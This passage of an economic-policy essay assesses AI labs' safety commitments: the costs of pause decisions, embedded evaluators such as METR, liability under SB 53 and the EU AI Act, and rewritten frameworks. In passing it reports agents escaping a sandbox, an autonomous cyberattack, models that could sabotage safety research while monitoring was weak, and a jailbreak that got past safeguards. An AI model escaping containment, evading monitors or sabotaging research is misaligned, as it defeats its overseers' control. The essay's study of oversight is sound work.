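Altman mainly objected to who was speaking, since criticism from a director carries unusual weight. His objection has little bearing on whether CSET was right about Claude, which is uncertain for other reasons. Nobody had yet sold a chatbot on a large scale, so nobody knows how much Anthropic gave up by holding Claude back, and a young company with few chips might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway. Few outsiders knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so the delay could impress them only after Anthropic told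 them about it. The story has since helped Anthropic's reputation, so the cost is probably at least partly reducible.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced several precautions. The most prominent was moving pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the next generation required better alignment and security "than we had at that time." Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the decision. According to Ortutay, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

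| Measure | Kind of cost | What would make it cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Installment, as lost revenue months later | The run was going to be late anyway |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Installment, paid for each model | The old model is nearly as useful to researchers |
| More than 100 technical staff move to safety and security | Installment, as slower work on capabilities | Anthropic soon moves them back |
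| Tighter security around the model's weights | Partly reducible, since it protects valuable property | Anthropic needed it in any case |

Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Pausing releases would cost a lab revenue sooner than starting training late, because a finished model could earn money immediately.

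Lotz reports that the 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", a phrase that leaves Anthropic some room to decide which models count. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one. In 14 days they could do work that would take 16.8 days with the old model, so waiting sets Anthropic back about three days per model. If the new model doubled their speed, waiting would set Anthropic back 14 days. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

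Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic would pay their salaries anyway, but it loses their work on capabilities. It would be hard to fake these moves because colleagues would notice, but outsiders can't tell how much of the new work is safety research and how much is security that any company with valuable secrets would want.

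Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 of October 26 that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to make its weights harder to steal. Anthropic didn't identify the model or give a date, so the delay may also be older than it looked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect revenue growth.

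If this was the same delay, people who bought shares in November could already have read about it. That would explain why Anthropic could go ahead with the sale without a separate announcement. If it was a different delay, Anthropic has twice postponed a training run for security reasons.

### How to price a delay

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and need its computers for the later stages of training. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception after so public a statement. Archimedes's question matters because a delay costs a lab nothing if the lab wasn't going to start on time. A rough estimate should include that possibility:

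expected cost = weeks lost × weekly revenue the new model would add × chance that the run would otherwise have started on time.

Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion for Anthropic, or about $1.29 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 20%, or $258 million a week, six weeks without it would cost $1.55 billion. If there was a 70% chance that the run would have started on time, the expected cost is about $1.1 billion. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the two assumptions.

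| Assumptions | Revenue added by the new model | Chance of starting on time | Expected cost of six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 30% | $0.12 billion |
| Middle | 20% | 70% | $1.1 billion |
| High | 50% | 95% | $3.7 billion |

The high estimate is about 30 times the low one, even though both use the same published revenue. The chance of starting on time is a particular problem, because Anthropic has a good idea of it and the public doesn't. Dated internal plans, or a record of chips reserved for November, would narrow the range more than any essay by Amodei could.

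These figures are for revenue, and the loss of profit would be smaller. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the quarter, and at that margin $1.1 billion of revenue would yield about $120 million of profit. Extra sales of a new model are probably more profitable than the average sale, so the lost profit may be several times higher. Anthropic could afford the loss either way, since by Mowshowitz's account it had $131 billion on hand in October, before the listing.

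The formula also leaves out some costs that could be larger. If every later model is six weeks late too, Anthropic will lose those sales again with each one. Customers who switch to a rival during the delay may never return, and Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Other omitted effects would lower the cost. Anthropic can use the idle computers for something else, and better security may prevent a theft that would cost it much more than six weeks of sales. I would guess that losing ground to rivals is the biggest of these effects, but it is also the hardest to estimate.

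### What the share price can and can't show

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) writes in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* ("Anthropic jumps 16% even as it slows AI development") that the company's market value rose by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion. This gain does not by itself show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing.

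The share price can't settle this, because even the high estimate above, $3.7 billion, is only 0.3% of the company's value the day before, or about 28 cents a share. Nobody could detect an effect that small in a share price that moves by several dollars a day. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reported that the stock fell 9% on November 24 and traded below its offer price of $83. The AI infrastructure companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell 8% the same day.

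Other news could also explain the rise on November 30. 정 notes that the Nasdaq index gained 1.45% and Alphabet, which owns part of Anthropic, gained 7.4%. The same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Some investors were probably also looking for a bargain after the previous week's fall. Amodei's essay was already out when the market opened, but Nolan reports that the shares were up only about 7% at that point. More than half of the gain came later in the day, which suggests that investors were reacting to more than the essay. The essay may not account for all of the opening jump either, because rumors of the encryption discovery had been circulating all weekend.

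Financial economists usually estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from the day's change. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few for a reliable estimate. Later prices don't help much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares reached $123.18 on December 3, while investors were still weighing the news about encryption.

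If investors did buy because of the delay, they might have thought it was cheap, or expensive but worthwhile because it made a theft or an accident less likely. They might also have valued the reputation it would bring. In any of these cases, other labs now have a commercial reason to announce delays, and the next delay will be weaker evidence of commitment. But Amodei decided before he knew how the market would respond, so his commitment should be judged by the cost he expected. His company's shares had just been trading below their offer price, and he could reasonably have feared a fall.

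### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

When OpenAI slowed down in August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, while smaller runs and tests continued.

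With the same revenue at stake, two weeks cost a third as much as six. Suspending the run may have been the larger sacrifice, but that depends on how long the run would have been delayed anyway.

The pause is weaker evidence of commitment than its cost suggests, because an uncommitted lab would also have wanted to avoid a second attack. If 95% of committed labs and 80% of uncommitted ones would pause after such an incident, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. If 40% of committed labs and 10% of uncommitted ones would delay a run without an incident, the ratio for that decision is 4. OpenAI's framework gave the company another reason to pause, because it calls for safeguards even during development once a model reaches the Critical level. To continue as before, the company would have had to explain why its rule didn't apply, which is how a tied-hands commitment should work.

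Some of the same skepticism applies to Anthropic's delay. Amodei called it proactive, but it came six days after the report that many of his employees feared the company's unreleased models. According to Nolan, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

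OpenAI got plenty of publicity for its pause, but little of it was flattering. ABC News mentioned the attack in its headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A lab can also make a real sacrifice for safety and still fail to make its systems safe. The improvements OpenAI made during the pause proved inadequate. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) reported on September 26 that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment.

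### Withheld models and the publicity they earn

OpenAI set the pattern for withholding a model in February 2019, when it announced the text generator GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk of misuse. Newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

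OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so withholding GPT-2 cost it no revenue. It did lose some goodwill among researchers, who accused it of seeking attention and of making its results harder to check. The decision also made the little-known lab famous a few months before Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it. Nobody has shown that the publicity led to the investment, but a lab with no commitment to safety could have made the same decision and given up very little. OpenAI's staff may still have been sincere. Two of them, Amodei and Jack Clark, have worried about misuse ever since.

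Anthropic had much more to lose when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *The Deferral Trap* describes the unusual result, a 244-page system card for a model the company didn't intend to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected technology companies use the model to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. In June it released Fable 5, a more heavily guarded model of the same class, to everyone.

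*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, presumably counting from before the April announcement. Radar Digital puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $627 million a week. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, a 17-week delay would have cost about $1.5 billion, minus whatever the selected companies paid. But Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need. If it couldn't have served a large new model to everybody in the spring, part of the delay cost it no revenue.

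Masnick (2026) suggests that the talk around Mythos was somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him the model was good and useful but not magical. A single decision can be both marketing and caution, since a company that restricts a dangerous tool also advertises it.

| Decision | What the lab gave up | Publicity | Another reason for it |
|---|---|---|---|
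| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | No revenue, some goodwill | Worldwide, for a lab with no product | Attention |
| Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | Unknown early revenue | Little at the time | Few chips, an untested market |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | Perhaps $1.5 billion | Heavy, much of it about the model's power | Too little computing power |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training and a longer wait for its largest run | Heavy, mostly about the attack | Fear of another incident |
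| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Perhaps $0.1 billion to $3.7 billion | Heavy, alongside a rising share price | Security it needed anyway |

An observer should subtract at least a rough estimate of the publicity's value from the cost. For GPT-2, the result was probably a net gain. For Mythos, it could be a net gain or a net loss, because Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that a sacrifice of $1.5 billion would be hard to see in the figures.

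The cost of turning customers away is easier to estimate, because those customers have usually shown that they would pay. Constantin reports that Amodei also cited Anthropic's refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. That policy also fits his long-standing argument for denying China advanced AI, so it is better evidence of his views on China than of his willingness to slow down.

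### Costs that others impose

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

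Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Neither ruling decided whether the government could ultimately keep the label.

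The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. The label was potentially much more expensive, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their defense work. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though a company seeking an injunction has an incentive to give a high figure. The dispute also won Anthropic admirers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

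The refusal is good evidence of commitment because the Pentagon had threatened the penalty in advance and Amodei could have avoided it by giving in. An uncommitted lab would probably have found wording that satisfied the Pentagon. But the evidence concerns two uses of AI Anthropic objected to, and a company could refuse both while racing to build more capable models.

Anthropic's other clash with the government that year is much less informative. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government. Fortune (2026) reports a warning that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions of dollars to a similar order. The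 episode shows how much a safety failure can cost but almost nothing about what Anthropic would willingly give up, because a careless lab with the same flaw in its model would have suffered the same loss.

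## Outside checks and legal liability

Dated internal plans would settle much of the argument over what Anthropic lost through its November delay, but only Anthropic has them. Outsiders can try to interpret a lab's silence about such facts, and they can press for inspectors and laws that make it harder for the lab to stay silent.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that staying silent can reveal what a speaker knows. Suppose each lab has a test result that measures how safe its new model is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A lab can publish the result or withhold it but can't fake it. If every lab withheld its result, a government would assume the average, 0.5, so any lab above 0.5 would gain by publishing. The government would then assume that the silent labs averaged 0.25, and any lab above 0.25 would publish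 too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a lab with a result of 0 has no reason to publish.

The government can treat a lab's silence as a sign of a bad result only if it knows that the lab has a result. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that bad news can stay hidden when listeners are unsure whether there is any news. Suppose results are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and 25 labs in 100 never ran the test and can't prove it. Of the other 75, 50 will publish results above one-third and 25 will hide lower ones. The government can't tell the labs hiding results from those that have none, so it rates every silent lab at one-third, even one whose result was 0.05.

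If only 4 labs in 100 had skipped the test, labs would hide only results below one-sixth. A public list of the tests each lab ran would therefore force labs to disclose some bad results, even if the list itself didn't include any results.

Labs may also stay silent if publishing would hurt them, for example because a result would help rivals or attackers. If the harm to a lab from publishing is equivalent to 0.1 on the safety scale, labs below 0.2 will keep quiet even when everyone knows they have a result. In practice, audiences may also be too trusting. In a simple disclosure game run by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who stayed silent.

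When a system card omits a result, readers are usually in Dye's situation because they don't know whether the lab ran the test, though the lab's past can help them judge. If the lab reported the test for its last three models but not for the fourth, it almost certainly still knows how to run it. If the lab's safety framework requires the test, the lab has either hidden the result or broken its own rule by not running the test. A missing result means much less if no lab has ever reported that test.

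Labs can also misinterpret missing answers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarized a staff survey on how far its models could automate research, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, as it judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

Anthropic decides what its risk reports include. Amodei's remedy is to embed evaluators in the company, where they can find out what information it has.

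### How the METR arrangement works

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access").

Six METR employees have hardware, a workplace and internal tools at Anthropic, with roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. An enforceable contract separates the six from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

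Outside evaluators are not allowed to see some information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it excludes architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and the harm from a leak would outweigh the information's value for assessing risk. Staff can still share architecture details with explicit internal approval. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed two of its own security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

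METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic sorts all its evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
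|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic thinks a narrow investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More than that | Anything outside the redaction categories, plus an opinion on the redactions |
| Third, so far only METR | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | The same as in the second tier |

The right to announce a redaction matters because readers of an ordinary system card can't tell whether anything is missing. If they see a redaction notice, they know that Anthropic chose to withhold something, though it may have had a good reason.

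Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and shouldn't depend on it for money or operations, but it already finds this hard to arrange. It works with the consulting firm Accenture and pays it directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither kind of funding exists yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given itself until December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

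### What METR has published

METR has published several assessments of Anthropic since September, under varying terms.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The model Mythos 5.1 | To review and edit it, with METR approving the final version | Not stated |
| October 20 | Misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions | To veto it or redact any part | Nothing |
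| November 5 | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | To redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from a note on independence by METR (2026). The second describes a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* adds that Anthropic's comments changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic removed nothing when its rights were strongest and a great deal when they were weaker, so an observer should look at how a lab uses its rights as well as what they are. None of the three cases seems to have used the October terms in full, because even in November Anthropic could redact material outside the preset categories.

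METR's October review was harsh even though Anthropic could have blocked it. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low as of July 15, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It doubted that Anthropic's method would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the unredacted report, which described worrying behavior by models and how the monitoring responded, METR concluded that two ways for models to sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

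METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first of the two November documents, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but took no money.

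The assessment is also a good check on a public statement. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, with a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. The public claim was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but most readers would have pictured a figure comfortably below two, and only someone with the private version could have noticed the difference.

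In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. The explanation is plausible because a description of how a lab doubled its speed would be useful to rivals. But a lab that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same explanation, and readers have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions.

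Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, had warned against this outcome in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that labs' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She would rather evaluators produced and published evidence than judged the claims. Outside scientists could then form their own views, and the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

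backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. Each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the report. OpenAI promised in September to admit embedded evaluators as well. Rubio-Licht reports that Musk instead proposes that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise and incentive to find faults, but also an incentive to exaggerate them, and few labs would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

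### Inspection without enforcement

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators station inside large banks. But a bank supervisor can order a bank to fix a problem, while METR can only publish what it finds. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise" without a clear allocation of responsibilities.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. It refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Anthropic could withdraw that access if METR became troublesome.

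The staffing problem and the threat of withdrawal are the strongest of these points. METR's publications make the charge that it is too friendly less convincing. In May it rejected the evidence in Anthropic's report, and by October it had more access than before. It can also fund its own work, having raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Still, an evaluator that is frank about small matters may hesitate over a finding that would end the relationship.

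METR can't compel AI labs to make changes, but legal power to do so wouldn't necessarily keep an outside evaluator from being too deferential. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, even though they could compel changes.

Publicity does have some effect. After METR's review of the February report, Anthropic was expected to revise the public version. In its October review, METR also asked Anthropic to run a full adversarial test of the monitoring system and to consider how AI might corrupt its internal safety decisions. If Anthropic runs the test and publishes the result, that will be better evidence of METR's influence than a revised report, since revising a document takes little effort.

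### Published promises under the law

Governments can enforce safety statements in ways that evaluators can't, and California's SB 53 does this for some of them. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. The same penalty applies if the developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

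A framework that began as a voluntary policy now legally binds the company, but the company still writes it. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* points out that the law simply requires large developers to draw up a plan and commit to it. A lab that promises less therefore has fewer legal obligations it could violate.

Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. They also dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that labs use only internally. Labs now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's emergency services office, so if the strongest models stay internal, the public will see less of their risk documentation.

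At its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A large lab might worry more about the headlines, or about other plaintiffs using the violation against it, than about a penalty of that size. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and disputed the group's reading of the framework, arguing that it required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. As of early December, California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under the law.

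The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving it incorrect or misleading information, up to the same limit. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $67 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion.

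Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Those that accept its safety chapter send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model. Most of this goes to officials in confidence, so labs may be more candid in these documents than in a system card.

### The state suits against OpenAI

Older laws against deceiving consumers also apply to AI companies. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that the states are challenging what the company said about the model rather than the model's dangers, and that their claims are untested.

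Florida had sued first, on June 1. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Florida also accuses the company of failing to warn users about self-harm, violence and addiction, according to State AG Report, and of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Later in June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating.

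These are accusations, not findings. Most attorneys general are elected politicians who gain attention from suing a famous company, so the number of states involved is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. Still, several offices thought the case was worth their time and money, which is some reason to take it seriously.

The suits could reveal more than any evaluator's report, because courts can order a company to hand over internal messages. If OpenAI's executives read a warning and then approved an advertisement that contradicted it, the messages would show this. But many such cases end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing and the documents stay private.

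The penalties could also be much larger than under SB 53. Florida's consumer law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, so if a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, the total could reach $1 billion. But the suits are mostly about harm to ordinary users, and a win for the states wouldn't show that OpenAI had misled anyone about catastrophic risk.

### Whether liability makes labs say less

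A company can avoid liability for false statements by making fewer statements or vaguer ones. Courts generally treat statements like "we care deeply about safety" as puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on. A company could lose a lawsuit over a specific claim, such as "we tested this model for 200 hours before release", if it were false.

Suppose a precise claim would earn a lab credibility worth $50 million, and the penalty for a false one is $2 billion. An honest lab that thinks it has a 4% chance of an innocent mistake faces an expected penalty of $80 million, so it keeps quiet. If a good-faith exemption cuts the chance of a penalty to 1%, the expected penalty falls to $20 million and the lab makes the claim. A lab that knows the claim is false and has a 30% chance of being caught still faces an expected penalty of $600 million, so it keeps quiet. The precise claim therefore distinguishes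 the two labs only if the exemption exists, since neither would make the claim otherwise.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the threat of lawsuits discourages disclosure. In 1998 Congress limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about the Year 2000 computer bug, because it believed that fear of lawsuits was keeping them from sharing what they knew. In 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies disclosed less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures.

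There is little evidence from AI companies that legal liability makes their safety statements vaguer or less frequent. Anthropic warns investors that others may use its statements about AI risk against it in court, so it has certainly considered the problem. Cotra's complaint about imprecise claims fits the theory, but the White House commitments of 2023 were just as vague, long before SB 53. Labs have also kept publishing since the law took effect, including Anthropic's 244-page system card for Mythos. And Anthropic cited competition as its reason for cutting METR's November assessment. Researchers could look for an effect by counting the claims in each lab's system cards, before and after January 2026, that an outsider could disprove if they were false.

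Liability could also reduce what evaluators see. Anthropic withholds legally privileged material, among other things, from METR, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to run sensitive investigations through its lawyers. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found this in cybersecurity when they interviewed more than 60 people about how companies respond to data breaches. Lawyers often told the technical investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a report at all. If AI labs begin to handle incidents this way, even an evaluator with access inside the company may find no written record of what went wrong.

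## How commitments are rewritten

Labs can't easily erase promises they have published, because old versions of their safety frameworks survive on company websites and in archives. These versions show that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have rewritten some of their best-known promises since 2023. Some revisions fixed rules that had worked badly, while others loosened a limit just as the company was approaching it.

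### Why early promises become hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why even a well-meaning government abandons good plans. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses there, its best choice is then to build the dams. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for dams it never wanted, even though each of its choices was sensible when made.

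In the paper's two-period model, people make a choice *x*₁ that depends partly on the policy *π*₂ they expect later. By the second period *x*₁ is fixed, so the policymaker picks whatever *π*₂ is best from then on. That ignores the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁, which was the reason for announcing the policy. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and it can arise even if no one lies, changes their values or learns anything new.

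Safety promises have the same weakness. Suppose a lab promises to pause if a model becomes too dangerous for the lab's safeguards, and the promise brings it recruits and goodwill worth $300 million. The lab thinks there is a 10% chance it will have to pause, which would cost it $2 billion. The expected cost is $200 million, so even a lab that means to keep the promise gains by making it. If the dangerous model arrives, pausing will cost the full $2 billion, and the lab will already have hired the recruits. It will then pause only if breaking its word would cost it more than $2 billion in lost trust.

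An audience that works this out won't believe the promise, and the lab will lose the $100 million it expected to gain. Kydland and Prescott recommend adopting simple rules, so that everyone notices a deviation, and making those rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest a two-year delay before new rules take effect, whereas labs can usually change their safety frameworks in a day.

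### Six forms of revision

| Form | What the lab does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced replacement | Publishes a new text and explains it | Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 |
| Unannounced edit | Changes the words without telling anyone | OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission in its tax filings |
| Changed definition | Keeps the promise but redefines a key term | Anthropic redefined the point at which AI can automate research |
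| New exception | Keeps the promise but exempts some cases | OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival had weaker ones |
| Missed deadline | Acts late or not at all | xAI promised a finished safety framework by May 2025 and published it in August |
| Quiet lapse | Stops acting on the promise without withdrawing it | OpenAI's pledge of computing power for alignment research |

People found the six edits to OpenAI's mission statement (Fortune, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026) by comparing documents from different years. The removal of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI's intentions changed, because its public charter had stated the mission without that word since 2018.

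The announcement of a new commitment can also hide the removal of an old one. In 2018 Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the list and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law. The announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, described global competition for leadership in AI but didn't mention that the list had been removed.

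### How to compare two versions

To see how a commitment has changed, a reader needs dated copies of the old and new versions, either from the company or from a public archive such as the Wayback Machine. The company's list of changes is useful but may be incomplete. In April 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that OpenAI had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (versions given extra training for a particular use) and had left this off its list of changes.

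Anthropic makes it easier than most companies do to compare versions of its policy. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) links to old versions and, for most of the small revisions, to a redline, a copy with every change marked. As of May 2026, it offered no redline for the much larger revisions of October 2024 and February 2026. A redline of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but readers had to compare the versions themselves for the changes that mattered most.

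Software can detect changes in wording but not whether they matter. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) stores each copy of a page with the time and a digital fingerprint. In August it reported an update to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but only a link to a featured article on the page had changed.

It helps to break each old promise into parts and look for every part in the new text. The table does this for Anthropic's promise to pause.

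| Part of the promise | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Anthropic can build models faster than it can meet the safety rules for them | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and either has a clear lead or knows that all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| What Anthropic must do | Pause scaling, delay release, or both | Delay development and release as needed |
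| If a rival is careless | The promise still applies, except in an extreme emergency | Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, it has not promised to delay |
| When it ends | When Anthropic meets the safety rules | When its safeguards are strong enough or, if it was in the lead, when it loses that lead |

The row on careless rivals shows how much changed between the two documents. A search for "delay" could miss this because the word appears in both.

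### OpenAI's 20% pledge

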